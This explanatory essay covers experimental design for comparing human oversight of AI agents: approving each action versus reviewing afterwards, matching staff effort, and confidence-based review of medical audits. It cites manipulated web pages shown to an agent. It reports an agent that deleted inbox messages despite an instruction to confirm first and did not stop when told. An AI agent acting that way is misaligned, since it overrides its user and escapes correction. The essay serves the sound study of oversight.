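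In the interviews, eight participants said they often missed an action while switching between the agent's plan and its actions. Thirteen had to guess why the agent made its choices. Some looked only at the product the agent had selected and never noticed the manipulation elsewhere on the page. In the questionnaire, participants reported noticing nothing manipulative in 66% of cases when overseeing the agent, compared with 59% when working alone.

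So people avoided more manipulation while noticing slightly less of it. One explanation is that they often stopped a task because the agent did something unexpected, such as accepting terms without scrolling through them. The agent itself also accounts for some of the avoidance. When the researchers ran Operator without a person, it avoided 11 of the manipulations and stopped to ask the user about the other five. Participants supervising the agent did worst on three of those five, with avoidance rates between 25% and 50%. People working alone also found those three hard, so the results don't prove that the load of supervising caused the failures. The researchers did not measure load, and watching a recording may be more or less demanding than overseeing an agent that can still do real damage.

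### Whether to match load between arms

If two arms take the same number of minutes but one is more demanding, it is debatable whether they use the same human effort. The argument for matching load as well as time is that load itself burdens the person. Hart lists fatigue, stress, illness and accidents among the possible consequences of keeping performance up. Suppose two arms each use ten hours of approver time, but the approvers in one can go straight on to other work while those in the other need a long break first. Counting only minutes treats these arms as equal and favors any design that gets more out of each minute by making the work harder.

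The case against matching cognitive load is that guidance works or fails partly by changing that load. Mitchell and colleagues argue that mentally overloaded people are especially likely to use quick shortcuts instead of careful judgement. A clear prompt may prevent harm because it leaves the approver with less to work out, and a comparison that equalises load removes that advantage.

Suppose two prompt designs each take three minutes per task. Approvers using clear summaries report a load of 40 and stop 60% of harmful actions, while approvers using raw commands report 65 and stop 40%. To match the load, a researcher could give the first group mental arithmetic to do between prompts until they also report 65. If their detection rate then falls to 45%, the difference between the groups shrinks from 20 percentage points to 5. That would suggest that most of the summaries' benefit comes from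 lower load. But a company deciding whether to adopt the summaries needs the 20-point figure, because its approvers would not be doing arithmetic between prompts.

Matching the arms on cognitive load is also difficult in practice. A researcher can fix each arm's minutes in advance but not its load, which depends on how the approvers experience the work. Selecting approvers who reported the same load afterwards can bias the comparison, because it adjusts for something measured after assignment. An autonomous arm like arm A also has no approver to fill in the questionnaire.

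Minutes also suit a budget better than load ratings because they can be added. Two approvers who each work 30 minutes use an hour in total, but two who each report a load of 50 do not have a combined load of 100. There is also no obvious way to decide how much low-load time equals an hour of high-load time.

For most comparisons, then, it is best to match the arms on time, measure load in both and report it beside the harm. If harm is lower in one arm and load is about the same, the approvers' time was better spent there. If harm is lower but load is higher, the improvement took extra effort that matching on time doesn't count, and it may not last through a full working day if detection falls as prompts accumulate. Approvers' pay can put a dollar figure on some of that effort. If staff would want $33 an hour for approval work instead of the $30 they accept for ordinary office work, the load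 adds $30 to the cost of the ten hours of approvals in arm B. This assumes people can judge in advance how demanding the work will be, so the estimate is more credible after they have tried it for a few shifts.

The effort statement needs another row for load, listing the questionnaire, when the approvers filled it in, the scoring method, and the six average ratings. For arm A, the entry for load during the run should be "no approver", because a zero would suggest that somebody supervised the agent and found the work effortless. The staff who repair the damage can rate their work in both arms, and searching for a missing contract may be more demanding than approving a rename.

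## Comparing harm at equal human effort

In the invented study, the step-guided arm had 9 percentage points less harm than the autonomous arm, but it also used ten hours of approver time before the handover, while the autonomous arm used none. There is a simple argument for giving both arms the same labour before comparing them:

1. The step-guided arm did less harm.
2. It also used more human labour.
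3. The same labour, spent in another way, might have prevented as much harm.

So the company cannot yet credit the reduction to step guidance. Step guidance may still be the best use of the ten hours, but the company has not tried any other use.

Psychotherapy researchers have good evidence for a version of the third premise. *When a Placebo Is Not a Placebo* reports that trials overestimate a therapy's efficacy when they compare it with a waiting list or no treatment. The therapy's advantage is smaller when patients in the control group also get a clinician's time. Arm A is like the waiting list, because nobody works on its tasks until after the handover. Weak comparisons are common in psychotherapy trials even though the field knows about the problem. *Comparing apples and oranges in youth depression treatments?* counted 62 control arms in such trials: 14 waiting lists, 28 usual care and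 only 20 of any other kind.

Yan's experiment with a simulated assistant is probably the closest real example of an equal-effort comparison of agent oversight. People who set rules beforehand spent nearly as much total time as people who approved every action, but they blocked only about 40% of the actions that went beyond the task (97 of 245), while those who approved every action blocked 59.6%.

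Yan measured the times but did not fix them, so they were similar by accident. The experiment is also weak evidence about work done before a run. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left most decisions to be made during the run. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group, 133 did so because someone approved them at a prompt. For private data, a "never" rule would have blocked all the overreach and none of the required actions, but only 10 of 35 people chose it. People who knew how the agent tended to behave might have used the same half-minute of setup much better.

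### A third arm for the invented study

Suppose the company adds arm C, again with 200 randomly assigned tasks. The agent runs autonomously, and then staff spend an average of 3 minutes per task checking the folder and restoring what they can before the handover. Harm remains in 16 tasks.

| Invented study | Arm A (autonomous) | Arm B (step-guided) | Arm C (autonomous, then review) |
|---|---|---|---|
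| Human work before handover | None | Approving each action | Reviewing and restoring |
| Hours of that work | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Tasks with harm at handover | 30 (15%) | 12 (6%) | 16 (8%) |

Harm fell by 9 points from arm A to arm B, and by 7 points when staff spent the labour in another way. The 95% confidence interval for the 2-point difference between the two uses runs from about −3 to 7 if the tasks are independent, so the study doesn't establish which use is better.

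The 7-point reduction in harm is specific to this kind of review, so these results don't show that labour in general prevents 7 points of harm and step guidance adds 2. If a fourth arm spent its ten hours on better instructions and ended with harm in 5% of tasks, approvals would be 1 point worse than that arm.

The 3 minutes per task must be an average. Judging by arm A, about 30 of arm C's tasks had harm before the review, so staff restored about 14. If each restoration took 20 minutes, as repairs do elsewhere in the invented study, the 14 restorations took 280 of the 600 minutes, leaving an average of 96 seconds to look at each folder. A strict limit of 3 minutes per task would have cut off all 14 restorations partway.

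### Objections to matching

Matching human effort makes sense even if human attention is the active ingredient of step guidance, because it gives the same amount of labour to another arm without taking any from arm B. *Considerations of trial design and conduct in behavioral interventions* raises a similar problem about controlling for attention in treatments of chronic pain, where attention can be especially potent if the treatment depends on the provider's involvement. Comparing arms A and B shows whether approvals prevent more harm than doing nothing, and comparing arms B and C shows whether they are a better use of ten hours than review. Where the labour has no other use, the comparison with arm A is enough. This is the case if safety rules already require someone to sit beside a machine all day and that person can do nothing but answer its prompts.

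Arm C's agent still meets the definition of an autonomous agent, despite the complaint that adding a person disqualifies it, because the staff start work only after the run ends. Arm C is also closer to ordinary use than arm A, since the developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed talked about reviewing finished output more than any other form of oversight. An arm with randomly timed checkpoints would not meet the definition, and a study should label it as a step-guided arm with arbitrary timing.

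More evidence supports the objection that minutes are the wrong thing to equalise. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, a new interface helped people find errors faster but did not help them find more errors, so time spent is a poor guide to how much protection their oversight provides. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* recommends that evaluations of oversight measure detection, the quality of interventions, time, cognitive load and how well people recover from a failure.

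A study should measure all of these but not equalise all of them. The company chooses how many minutes people spend, while detection and recovery depend on how well they use that time. If a researcher picked approvers and reviewers so that both groups caught the same share of harmful actions, this would remove much of the difference the study was meant to find.

Human effort can be measured more finely than by counting minutes or questions. In *Ask Less, Ask Better*, Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026) count one unit of effort for every question an agent asks the user, up to one more if the question is hard to read, and up to one more if it is not worth asking. They showed people pairs of conversations with the same number of questions and asked which demanded more effort. Excluding ties, people agreed with the measure 75% of the time, so it captures differences in effort that a question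 count misses. But one language model scores the questions and another simulates the user, which makes the measure more useful for choosing between agent designs than for matching the hours of real staff.

Irreversible harm is the most serious difficulty for arm C, because a later review can't undo it. If 20 of arm A's 30 harmed tasks involved irreversible harm, even a perfect review would leave about 20 harmed tasks in arm C, compared with 12 in arm B. Arm C can match arm B only if the harm is irreversible in no more than 12 of the 30 tasks.

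This is a good reason to expect step guidance to do better on some tasks, but not to avoid the comparison, which counts harm at the handover and would show the advantage. A study should also report permanent losses separately. Suppose all 16 harmed tasks in arm C involve a permanent loss but only 6 of the 12 in arm B do. The rates of permanent loss are then 8% and 3%, a gap of 5 points, compared with 2 points for all harm.

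Irreversible harm is also a reason to include an arm in which people do their work before the run. They should use that time to set limits that software enforces, because an agent may ignore a written instruction. Yan cites a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and didn't stop when she told it to. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* also recommends drafts, dry runs and staged execution, which keep more actions reversible.

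### What the comparison arm can do with its budget

Researchers can assign the comparison arm's ten hours to steering the agent, monitoring it in real time or auditing its work afterwards, the three main practices that Passi and Singh describe in *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026). The choice depends on what the researchers want to test against approvals.

Three minutes per task is enough to write a fuller instruction that lists what the agent may and may not touch. A similar passage sharply reduced out-of-scope actions in the experiment by Qu and colleagues. Staff could also pool the ten hours and write one set of enforced permissions for all 200 tasks. Either way, they need to know where the agent tends to go wrong. Zhang and colleagues used about 20% of their tasks to develop prompts and the rest for testing. The same split would let staff learn from the practice tasks without tailoring their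 rules to the test tasks. The practice time counts as human effort if another company would need it too.

Reviewers need good tools for the comparison to be fair. A list of the agent's deletions lets them start with the riskiest changes, and a backup lets them restore files. If arm C has a backup, arm B should have one too. Otherwise the arms would differ in how recoverable the damage is, as well as in how people spend their time.

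Comparing an agent against randomly timed checkpoints tests only whether it matters when the agent stops. This comparison isn't useful for arm B, which already stops before every action, but it suits an agent that chooses when to stop, such as one that asks only before a deletion. If that agent does less harm than one that stops equally often at random, the difference is due to the timing of its questions.

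*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) shows how an experimenter can set the timing of clarifications. It calculated the average number of actions over three reference runs for each model and task, then inserted a clarification at 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of that average, regardless of what the agent needed at that point. If the average is 20 actions, the 30% point falls at action 6. This method can make human effort unequal when runs vary in length. A run that finishes after 15 actions never reaches a checkpoint planned for action 18, so its approver does less work than planned.

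### Yoked controls

A yoked control run stops for approval at the same points as another run. Suppose an agent that asks before deletions stops before actions 6 and 17 in one run. The yoked run also stops before its own actions 6 and 17, even if both are harmless renames. Each run gets two approvals, so a difference in harm should come from their timing. The researcher still has to compare the minutes people spend on approvals, because they may take longer to judge a deletion than a rename.

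Faber, Dankbaar and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of adaptive scaffolding on performance, cognitive load and engagement*, used this design with 62 medical students who played a game about treating emergency patients. They paired students from the same university with similar experience of emergency care. One student in each pair got extra help when their play suggested they needed it, and the other got the same help in the same scenarios, whether or not they needed it.

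The trial found no difference between the groups. The researchers plausibly attribute this to yoked students receiving help that happened to suit them in 64.9% of scenarios. In an exploratory analysis comparing help that suited students with help that didn't, the suitable help seemed to make students faster and reduce their cognitive load.

The same coincidence could hide a real effect in a study of agents. Suppose well-timed checkpoints reduce the share of tasks with harm by 10 percentage points compared with badly timed ones, and 64.9% of the yoked runs get good timing by luck. The arms then differ only in the remaining 35.1% of runs, so the measured gap is 3.5 points. Detecting a 3.5-point gap takes about eight times as many tasks as detecting a 10-point gap (1/0.351²).

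Pairing runs of different tasks would reduce the coincidences, but it would mix the benefit of stopping at the right moment with the benefit of giving difficult tasks more attention. For example, if a difficult task prompts ten questions, its yoked partner gets ten checkpoints even if the partner's task is easy. It is probably better to pair runs of the same task, accept some coincidences, and report how often they occurred.

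Researchers can yoke time as well as the number of stops. *Attentional bias modification in depression through gaze contingencies and regulatory control* plans a trial that trains people to look at certain images, such as happy faces. For the trained group, each exercise lasts until the person has looked at those images for long enough. The control group sees the images for the average time the trained group needed, wherever they look. Similarly, an approver at a yoked checkpoint could get the average time that approvers in the other arm took.

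### Attention-matched controls

An attention-matched control gives patients as much contact with a clinician as the treatment does, but with different content. *The design and evaluation of a health education control* describes one for a trial of cognitive behavioural therapy after brain injury. Both groups had eight 60-minute sessions over eight weeks, and the same six neuropsychologists delivered the therapy to one group and health education to the other. In the protocol for *Breathing control training as a treatment for functional seizures (BREATHS trial)*, physiotherapists have friendly conversations ("befriending") with the control patients, with the same timing and length as the breathing sessions.

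Sharing staff between arms also works well in studies of agents. If the same people approve actions in arm B and review folders in arm C, a difference in harm is less likely to come from one group being more skilled.

Befriending is meant to have no specific benefit on most outcomes, because the trial aims to isolate what breathing control adds to a clinician's company. Arm C's staff, by contrast, should prevent as much harm as they can. A true placebo, such as three minutes spent reading about file management, would show only that approving actions is better than wasting the time, which isn't useful for companies to know.

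*Considerations of trial design and conduct in behavioral interventions* also raises the concern that a control designed to be inert may help patients by accident. This isn't a flaw in arm C, which is supposed to help. A dull control does cause practical problems, and *Attention placebo control in randomized controlled trials of psychosocial interventions* (Popp and Schneider, 2015) discusses how to avoid side effects and high drop-out. Staff who think their reviews are pointless may skim them, which would make arm B look better than it is.

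### How many tasks the comparison needs

The gap between two active uses of labour is usually smaller than the gap between labour and none, so an equal-effort comparison needs more tasks. For two arms with harm rates *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub>, the approximate number of tasks per arm is:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>) + *p*<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>)] / (*p*<sub>1</sub> − *p*<sub>2</sub>)²

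The 1.96 comes from a 95% confidence level. The 0.84 gives the study an 80% chance of detecting a difference of this size if it exists, which is called its power.

For rates of 15% and 6%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.1839 / 0.0081, or about 180 tasks per arm, so the invented study's 200 are enough. For rates of 8% and 6%, it gives 7.84 × 0.13 / 0.0004, or about 2,550 tasks per arm. At 3 minutes per task, each arm would need about 127 hours of staff time.

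Even these numbers assume that every task gives independent information. In arm B, five people handle 40 tasks each, and a careless approver may let harm through in many of them. The usual correction multiplies the sample size by the design effect:

*D* = 1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*

Here *m* is the number of tasks per approver, and *ρ* (the intraclass correlation) is the share of the variation in outcomes that comes from differences between approvers. If *ρ* is 0.05, *D* is 1 + 39 × 0.05 = 2.95. Comparing arms B and C then requires about 7,520 tasks per arm, or 188 people handling 40 tasks each.

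Adding tasks without adding approvers soon stops helping. With *k* approvers, an arm can never provide more information than *k*/*ρ* independent tasks. At *ρ* = 0.05, five approvers provide at most as much information as 5/0.05 = 100 independent tasks, even if they each handle thousands.

Clustering also makes the invented study's original result less certain. Arm A has no approvers, so the uncertainty grows only in arm B. With *ρ* at 0.05, the interval around the 9-point difference widens from roughly 3–15 points to roughly 1.5–16.5 points.

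Yan's data give some idea of how large the effect can be with real people. Each person judged seven overreaching actions. If all these decisions were independent, the 20-point difference between approving every action and setting rules would have an interval of about ±8.7 points. Yan allowed for repeated decisions by the same person and reported ±12 points. Squaring the ratio of these widths gives a design effect of about 1.9, which implies a *ρ* of about 0.15. This estimate is rough because Yan's model also accounts for differences between actions. A company's trained staff may differ less from one another than Yan's online participants did.

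Few studies of agents could recruit 188 people per arm, but researchers can reduce that number. If each person works in both arms, in random order, most of the differences between people cancel out. Researchers can also choose tasks on which agents often do damage. If the rates were 32% and 24% instead of 8% and 6%, the formula would give 490 tasks per arm before the correction for clustering. The result would then apply to risky tasks, which may be the ones the company most needs to know about.

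### Three ways to match the labour

A fixed cap on each arm's effort is easy to enforce, but people may not use the whole allowance. If arm C's reviewers stopped after an average of 2 minutes, they would use 6.7 hours, while arm B's approvers used 10. Zhang and colleagues showed how this can happen in experiments that capped the number of questions an agent could ask. When they added a step in which the agent checked each proposed question against what the user had already told it, the attention cost fell by another 13% under the same cap. Without any cap, the agents asked an average of 2.84 questions per customer-service task, so a cap of three would often have made no difference.

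A cap can also leave some work uncounted. Zhang and colleagues exempt exchanges that the company's own policy requires, such as checking the user's identity. This is reasonable when every agent faces the same requirements, but a study whose arms use different kinds of oversight should count every exchange.

Alternatively, the company can pay people for a fixed time. In each arm of the invented study, it could book five people for two hours each and give them 40 tasks. Anyone who finishes early goes back over their riskiest decisions until the time is up. Attention-matched trials use much the same method when they give every patient eight one-hour sessions. The method keeps paid time equal, but it can't stop people from working slowly to fill the two hours, so the company should also log when they are active. It also needs a rule for tasks left unfinished when time runs out. For example, arm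 B's could run without approvals and arm C's could go to the handover unchecked.

For most comparisons, paying staff for a fixed time is better because it equalises what the employer spends. A cap suits a company that wants to know what happens when staff may use up to ten hours but don't have to.

The remaining option is to let effort vary, record it, and adjust for it statistically afterwards. This needs no planning, but it can give a badly wrong answer. For arms A and B, the adjustment isn't possible because no task in arm A used approver time and every task in arm B did, so there are no tasks with equal effort to compare.

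### Why adjusting for observed effort misleads

People spend more time on a task when the agent behaves badly, so their effort is partly a result of how the run went. Tasks that took people the same time in both arms may therefore differ in other ways.

This example uses made-up numbers and is separate from the invented study. Each arm has 100 easy tasks and 100 hard ones. In both arms, harm remains in 2% of the easy tasks and 20% of the hard ones, so step guidance makes no difference to harm. Approvers in the step-guided arm spend a long time on every hard task and half of the easy ones. Reviewers in the autonomous arm spend a long time only on the half of the hard tasks where something looks wrong at first glance.

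| Human time on the task | Step-guided arm: harmed tasks | Review arm: harmed tasks | Apparent benefit of step guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 1 of 50 (2%) | 12 of 150 (8%) | 6 points |
| Long | 21 of 150 (14%) | 10 of 50 (20%) | 6 points |
| All tasks | 22 of 200 (11%) | 22 of 200 (11%) | None |

An analyst who adjusted for time would wrongly report that step guidance prevents 6 points of harm. That difference appears among both the short tasks and the long ones, but it comes from the mix of easy and hard tasks in each arm. The step-guided arm's short tasks are all easy, while a third of the review arm's short tasks are hard ones where nobody noticed a problem. The review arm's long tasks are all hard, while the step-guided arm's long tasks include 50 easy ones.

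Statisticians call this post-treatment bias, because the analyst adjusts for something that the treatment can change. *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment* (Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres, 2018) explains that the bias can be any size and in either direction. Its example is a civics class meant to raise voter turnout. Suppose researchers compare students who took the class with students who didn't, but include only those with little interest in politics after the class ends. Those who took the class and still have little interest are probably the hardest to persuade, while the other group includes students whose interest the class would have raised. The class can then seem to reduce turnout even if it actually increases turnout.

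The mistake is common. Montgomery and colleagues examined 75 experimental studies published in three leading political science journals between 2012 and 2014. Of these, 35 adjusted for or selected on a variable that the treatment could have affected, and in nine of those 35, the article's own analysis showed that it had.

Adjusting for something fixed before the random assignment is safe. If the company in the example had rated each task as easy or hard beforehand, it could compare tasks within each rating, 2% with 2% and 20% with 20%, and would correctly find no difference.

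Imprecise time records add a different error. *Control of Spurious Association and the Reliability of the Controlled Variable* (Kahneman, 1965) shows that adjusting for an unreliable measure corrects too little. Suppose one arm gets 3 more minutes per task, each minute prevents 1 point of harm, and 30% of the variation in logged minutes within each arm is random error. In the simplest case, the adjustment removes 2.1 of the 3 points, and the other 0.9 looks like a benefit of the arm's design. Better logs would reduce this error but not the bias in the table.

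Replaying a recorded run keeps the agent's behaviour the same in each arm. *Task-State Governance* (2026) used replay to compare a new control console with supervision through conversation. Human effort still varied. The median time to intervene was 85.3 seconds with the console and 65.7 seconds with conversation, while the average workload score was lower with the console (29.8 against 39.1). Either difference could be due to chance. A replay study therefore also needs a time budget, and it can't show how an agent would have responded to different guidance.

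### A comparison of four oversight strategies

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, had 48 people supervise agents on live websites under four strategies, which differed in how people delegated work and how closely they stayed involved. Strategy affected how often people faced problematic actions more reliably than it affected their success in correcting those actions once they were visible. Agents took fewer problematic actions under plan-based strategies, but people's success in correcting them did not improve as much.

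The remaining harm is the number of problematic actions multiplied by the share that nobody corrects, so both matter. If people correct the same share under two strategies, the strategy with half as many problematic actions leaves half as much harm. On this evidence, an hour of planning could prevent more harm than an hour of watching the agent.

The study doesn't establish that plan-based strategies reduce harm at equal human effort. Its abstract doesn't report measuring or matching the time people spent on each strategy. Without those times, agents may have caused fewer problems under plan-based strategies either because planning is a better use of each minute or because people spent more minutes on it.

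The finding about corrections also needs careful interpretation, because it covers only the problematic actions that occurred, and the strategy affected which ones did. Suppose agents working without a plan take 20 obvious and 20 subtle problematic actions, and people correct 80% of the obvious ones and 20% of the subtle ones, or 20 of the 40 overall (50%). A plan then prevents 15 of the obvious actions and 5 of the subtle ones. People are still as good at correcting each kind, but they now correct 4 of the 5 obvious actions and 3 of the 15 subtle ones, or 7 of 20 overall (35%). Their correction rate has fallen even though the number of uncorrected actions has dropped from 20 to 13. A fair comparison would give each strategy the same staff hours and count the remaining harm across all tasks, including those where nothing went wrong.

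## Comparing human effort at equal reliability

A regulator or a contract may already limit how many errors a hospital or bank can accept. The hospital or bank then needs to know how much staff time each agent would take to stay within that limit. An equal-outcome comparison measures that time, instead of giving each agent the same staff hours and comparing the harm.

### The cheapest review rule that meets a target

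*READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure for such comparisons, developed at the data company Scale AI and tested on medical audits. In each audit, an agent searches a patient's record to answer a question, such as whether the patient developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. It gives a verdict of "yes", "no" or one of two kinds of "indeterminate", and a confidence percentage. Under the review rule, the hospital accepts verdicts at or above a confidence threshold without checking them, and a clinician reviews the rest.

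The reliability of the agent and the clinicians together is:

reliability = *c* × *a* + (1 − *c*) × *h*

Here *c* is the share of cases the hospital accepts without review, *a* is the agent's accuracy on those cases, and *h* is the share of reviewed cases that end with the right verdict. If the agent costs *k* per case and a review costs *w*, the cost per case is:

cost = *k* + (1 − *c*) × *w*

The agent uses the same resources under every threshold, so the most efficient rule is the one that meets the target with the fewest reviews.

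A threshold that just meets the target on the cases used to choose it will often miss the target on new ones. Chatrath and colleagues split their 750 cases at random into two halves. On one half, they looked for the threshold that required the least review while keeping estimated reliability at least 5 percentage points above the target. They then applied that threshold, unchanged, to the other half. The system qualified only if the lower bound of a one-sided 95% confidence interval for its reliability was at or above the target. Across a range of targets, 95% of rules qualified with the 5-point margin and only 46% without it.

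### Similar accuracy, different amounts of review

Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4, two of the 16 systems the study tested, had almost the same accuracy without review but needed different amounts of review to qualify at a target of 76%.

| Target reliability of 76% | Sonnet 5 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without review | 72.5% | 72.8% |
| Cases sent to review | 29.6% | 39.2% |
| Accuracy on accepted cases (implied) | 84% | 78% |
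| Estimated reliability with review | 85.6% | 82.8% |
| Lower confidence limit | 82.6% | 79.7% |
| Review time per 1,000 cases, at an assumed 10 minutes each | 49.3 hours | 65.3 hours |

On 1,000 cases, clinicians would review 296 of Sonnet 5's verdicts and 392 of GPT-5.4's. At 10 minutes each, the 96 extra reviews for GPT-5.4 would take 16 hours.

The difference arises because Sonnet 5's confidence figures are a better guide to which verdicts are wrong. If one picks a correct and a wrong verdict at random, the correct one has the higher confidence about 68% of the time for Sonnet 5 and 60% for GPT-5.4, counting ties as half. If the hospital chose cases for review at random, it would have to review about 49% of Sonnet 5's cases and 48% of GPT-5.4's to reach 81% (the target plus the margin). Choosing cases by confidence instead saves a lot of review with Sonnet 5 and less with GPT-5.4.

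This comparison isn't quite at equal reliability, because Sonnet 5 exceeded the shared target by more than GPT-5.4 did. Chatrath and colleagues also report the least review each system needed to reach a given reliability on the held-out cases. For 80% reliability, Sonnet 5 needed 12.0% review and GPT-5.4 needed 29.3%, a difference of about 29 hours per 1,000 cases. These thresholds were chosen using the held-out results, so they are weaker evidence about new cases, but they suggest that the 16-hour figure understates the gap.

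Overshooting the reliability target can also reverse a comparison. Qwen-3.7-Plus and MiniMax-M3 were equally accurate without review, and Qwen's confidence values predicted its errors better. Yet 61.9% of Qwen's cases needed review, compared with 33.9% of MiniMax's. Qwen gave few distinct confidence values, so the nearest threshold that met the target raised its reliability to 87.4%, well above the target. A study should therefore report the effort needed at several targets, along with the reliability each system achieved.

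The lowest review rate also depends on which rules the researchers tried. When they tested a rule that sent every "indeterminate" verdict and every other low-confidence verdict to review, Sonnet 5 qualified with 21.1% review and GPT-5.4 with 31.2%. Each system needed about 8 percentage points less review, but the gap between them barely changed.

The hours also depend on the assumed 10 minutes per review, because the study counted reviews but did not time them. If the cases Sonnet 5 sends to review are harder and take 13.2 minutes each, while GPT-5.4's take 10, the two systems need the same number of hours.

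### Where the reviewer's success rate comes from

No clinicians reviewed the cases in this study. Chatrath and colleagues instead assumed that reviewers would reach the right verdict 90% of the time (*h* = 0.9), and they state that every result depends on this assumption. To show how much it matters, they calculate a break-even rate, the lowest reviewer success rate at which a system still qualifies with its chosen threshold.

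For Sonnet 5, the hospital accepts 70.4% of verdicts, and the lower confidence limit for their accuracy is about 79.5%. These cases contribute 0.704 × 0.795 = 0.560 to the reliability. The reviewed cases, which make up 29.6% of the total, must contribute the other 0.200, so reviewers must be right at least 0.200/0.296, or about 68%, of the time. The same calculation for GPT-5.4 gives 80.5%. If reviewers were right 75% of the time, Sonnet 5 would qualify but GPT-5.4 would not.

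Some systems, such as GLM-5.2, have no break-even rate. GLM-5.2 sent 10.9% of cases to review and had an estimated reliability of 76.2%, but its lower confidence limit was 72.5%. Even perfect reviewers would raise that limit by only about 1 point because they would see so few cases.

Changing the assumed success rate also changes which threshold requires the least human effort. When Chatrath and colleagues repeated the whole procedure with other rates, the gap between the two systems varied widely.

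| Assumed reviewer success rate | Sonnet 5: share reviewed | GPT-5.4: share reviewed | Gap per 1,000 cases, at 10 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 41.6% | 68.8% | 45 hours |
| 85% | 29.6% | 49.9% | 34 hours |
| 90% | 29.6% | 39.2% | 16 hours |
| 95% | 25.6% | 29.3% | 6 hours |
| 100% | 25.6% | 27.2% | 3 hours |

It is hard to know which row is realistic. In the web-browsing experiment described earlier, people judged 73% to 77% of the agent's answers correctly, depending on the interface, which is above Sonnet 5's break-even rate and below GPT-5.4's. Those participants were not clinicians, so the figure may be too low for a hospital. But they only had to judge whether an answer was right, while a clinician who rejects a verdict must also supply the correct one. Reviewers also see the cases on which the agent was least confident. If people find those cases harder too, their success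 rate could change with the threshold, which a single assumed rate doesn't allow for.

The assumption limits which targets are possible. If reviewers are right 90% of the time and the accepted verdicts are less accurate than that, no amount of review can raise reliability above 90%.

The definition of success also matters, especially for harmful side effects, because an agent can give the right verdict and still do something wrong along the way. Chatrath and colleagues repeated the analysis, counting a correct verdict as a failure if the audit process had a serious defect. Sonnet 5 then needed a review rate of 41.6% and GPT-5.4 needed 46.9%, so the gap shrank from about 10 points to 5. For agents that can delete files, the reliability target should be based on the share of tasks that end without harm.

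### Why step guidance must be run live

Chatrath and colleagues ran each system once on each case, 12,000 runs in all, and then tried different thresholds on the saved results. This works because the threshold takes effect only after the agent has finished, so the agent's searches and verdict are the same whether or not a clinician reviews them.

Researchers could measure the reviewers' success rate in the same way. Clinicians would review all 375 held-out cases once, which takes 62.5 hours at 10 minutes each. For any threshold, the researchers would then look up the clinicians' decisions on the cases it sends to review. Clinicians might be more alert, or more tired, if they saw only the doubtful cases, so the chosen rule would still need a live trial.

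Replay fails for step-guided agents because an approver's decision changes what the agent does next. Suppose the agent in the invented study proposes deleting a folder of old contracts at action 7, and the approver refuses. The agent might archive the folder instead, ask a question, or try to delete the files one at a time. A recording from arm A shows none of these responses, because the deletion went ahead there and actions 8 to 20 followed from it. If a researcher crosses the deletion off the recording and counts the harm as prevented, they assume that the agent would have done no other damage instead.

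Even occasional refusals make most recordings unusable. If approvers refuse 5% of actions and the refusals are independent, 64% of 20-action runs (1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup>) contain at least one refusal. A recording can still show which prompts the approver would have seen before the first refusal, which helps estimate labour but not harm.

Each version of step guidance therefore has to be run live, with real approvers or simulated ones who decide much as real people do. Testing five approval rules on 375 tasks each takes 1,875 runs and, at arm B's 3 minutes per task, about 94 hours of approver time. The formulas for reliability and cost also apply to live runs, but Chatrath and colleagues leave large-scale tests of such runs to future work. Their results concern autonomous agents with a review at the end and don't show how much effort a step-guided agent would need to reach 76%.

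### Return on Human Effort

Some researchers combine performance and labour in a single number. Hoque, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Fleet-DAgger*, proposed one called Return on Human Effort for fleets of robots that get help from remote human supervisors:

Return on Human Effort = (*M*/*N*) × total reward / (1 + total human time)

*M* is the number of supervisors and *N* is the number of robots. The score is the expected value of this expression over many runs. In the experiments, robots earned one point of reward for each completed task, and the researchers measured human time in hundreds of simulation steps. Adding 1 to the human time prevents division by zero when nobody helps. If 100 robots with 10 supervisors complete 500 tasks and use 40 units of human time, the score is 0.1 × 500/41, or about 1.2.

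Hoque and colleagues simulated a fleet of that size on three tasks: walking on two legs, walking on four, and handling a cube with a robotic hand. Software simulated the supervisors. The robots learned from each intervention, so early help could reduce the need for help later. The researchers' new method for deciding which robots to help scored up to 8.8 times higher than the methods they compared it with.

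The researchers set one of those methods, which chose robots at random, to use the same expected amount of human time as the new method. This equal-effort comparison is easier to interpret than the ratio. While the robots were learning, the new method led to more completed tasks than random allocation in all three simulations. The researchers then ran the trained robots with supervisors who only reset them after failures. The robots that had learned from randomly allocated help did almost as well as those trained with the new method at two-legged walking (746 successes against 771) and better with the cube (7,360 against 6,033). The figure of 8.8 is the new method's largest advantage over any comparison method, so it doesn't mean that the new method was 8.8 times better than random allocation. With four real robot arms and two human supervisors, the new method's advantage was small.

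### How ratios mislead

The worse option can have the higher ratio even when all the measurements are correct. Suppose one system earns a reward of 100 for 10 units of human time and another earns 150 for 30. Ignoring the 1 in the formula, their ratios are 10 and 5. But if a point of reward is worth $20 and a unit of human time costs $30, the first system yields $2,000 − $300 = $1,700 and the second yields $3,000 − $900 = $2,100. The second is better because its extra 50 points are worth $1,000 and cost only $600 in extra labour.

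The ratio is the right guide when human time is scarce and there is plenty of similar work to do. With 30 units of human time, an organisation could run three copies of the first system and earn 300 points instead of 150. The company in the invented study can't do this, because it has a fixed number of folders to tidy.

The simulations by Hoque and colleagues show the same problem. On the two walking tasks, robots completed more tasks when they had more supervisors, with little further gain beyond 25, but the ratio was highest with 10. The researchers take this as a sign that larger teams give unnecessary help. The ratio can't establish this, though it may be true, because it doesn't include the value of an extra completed task.

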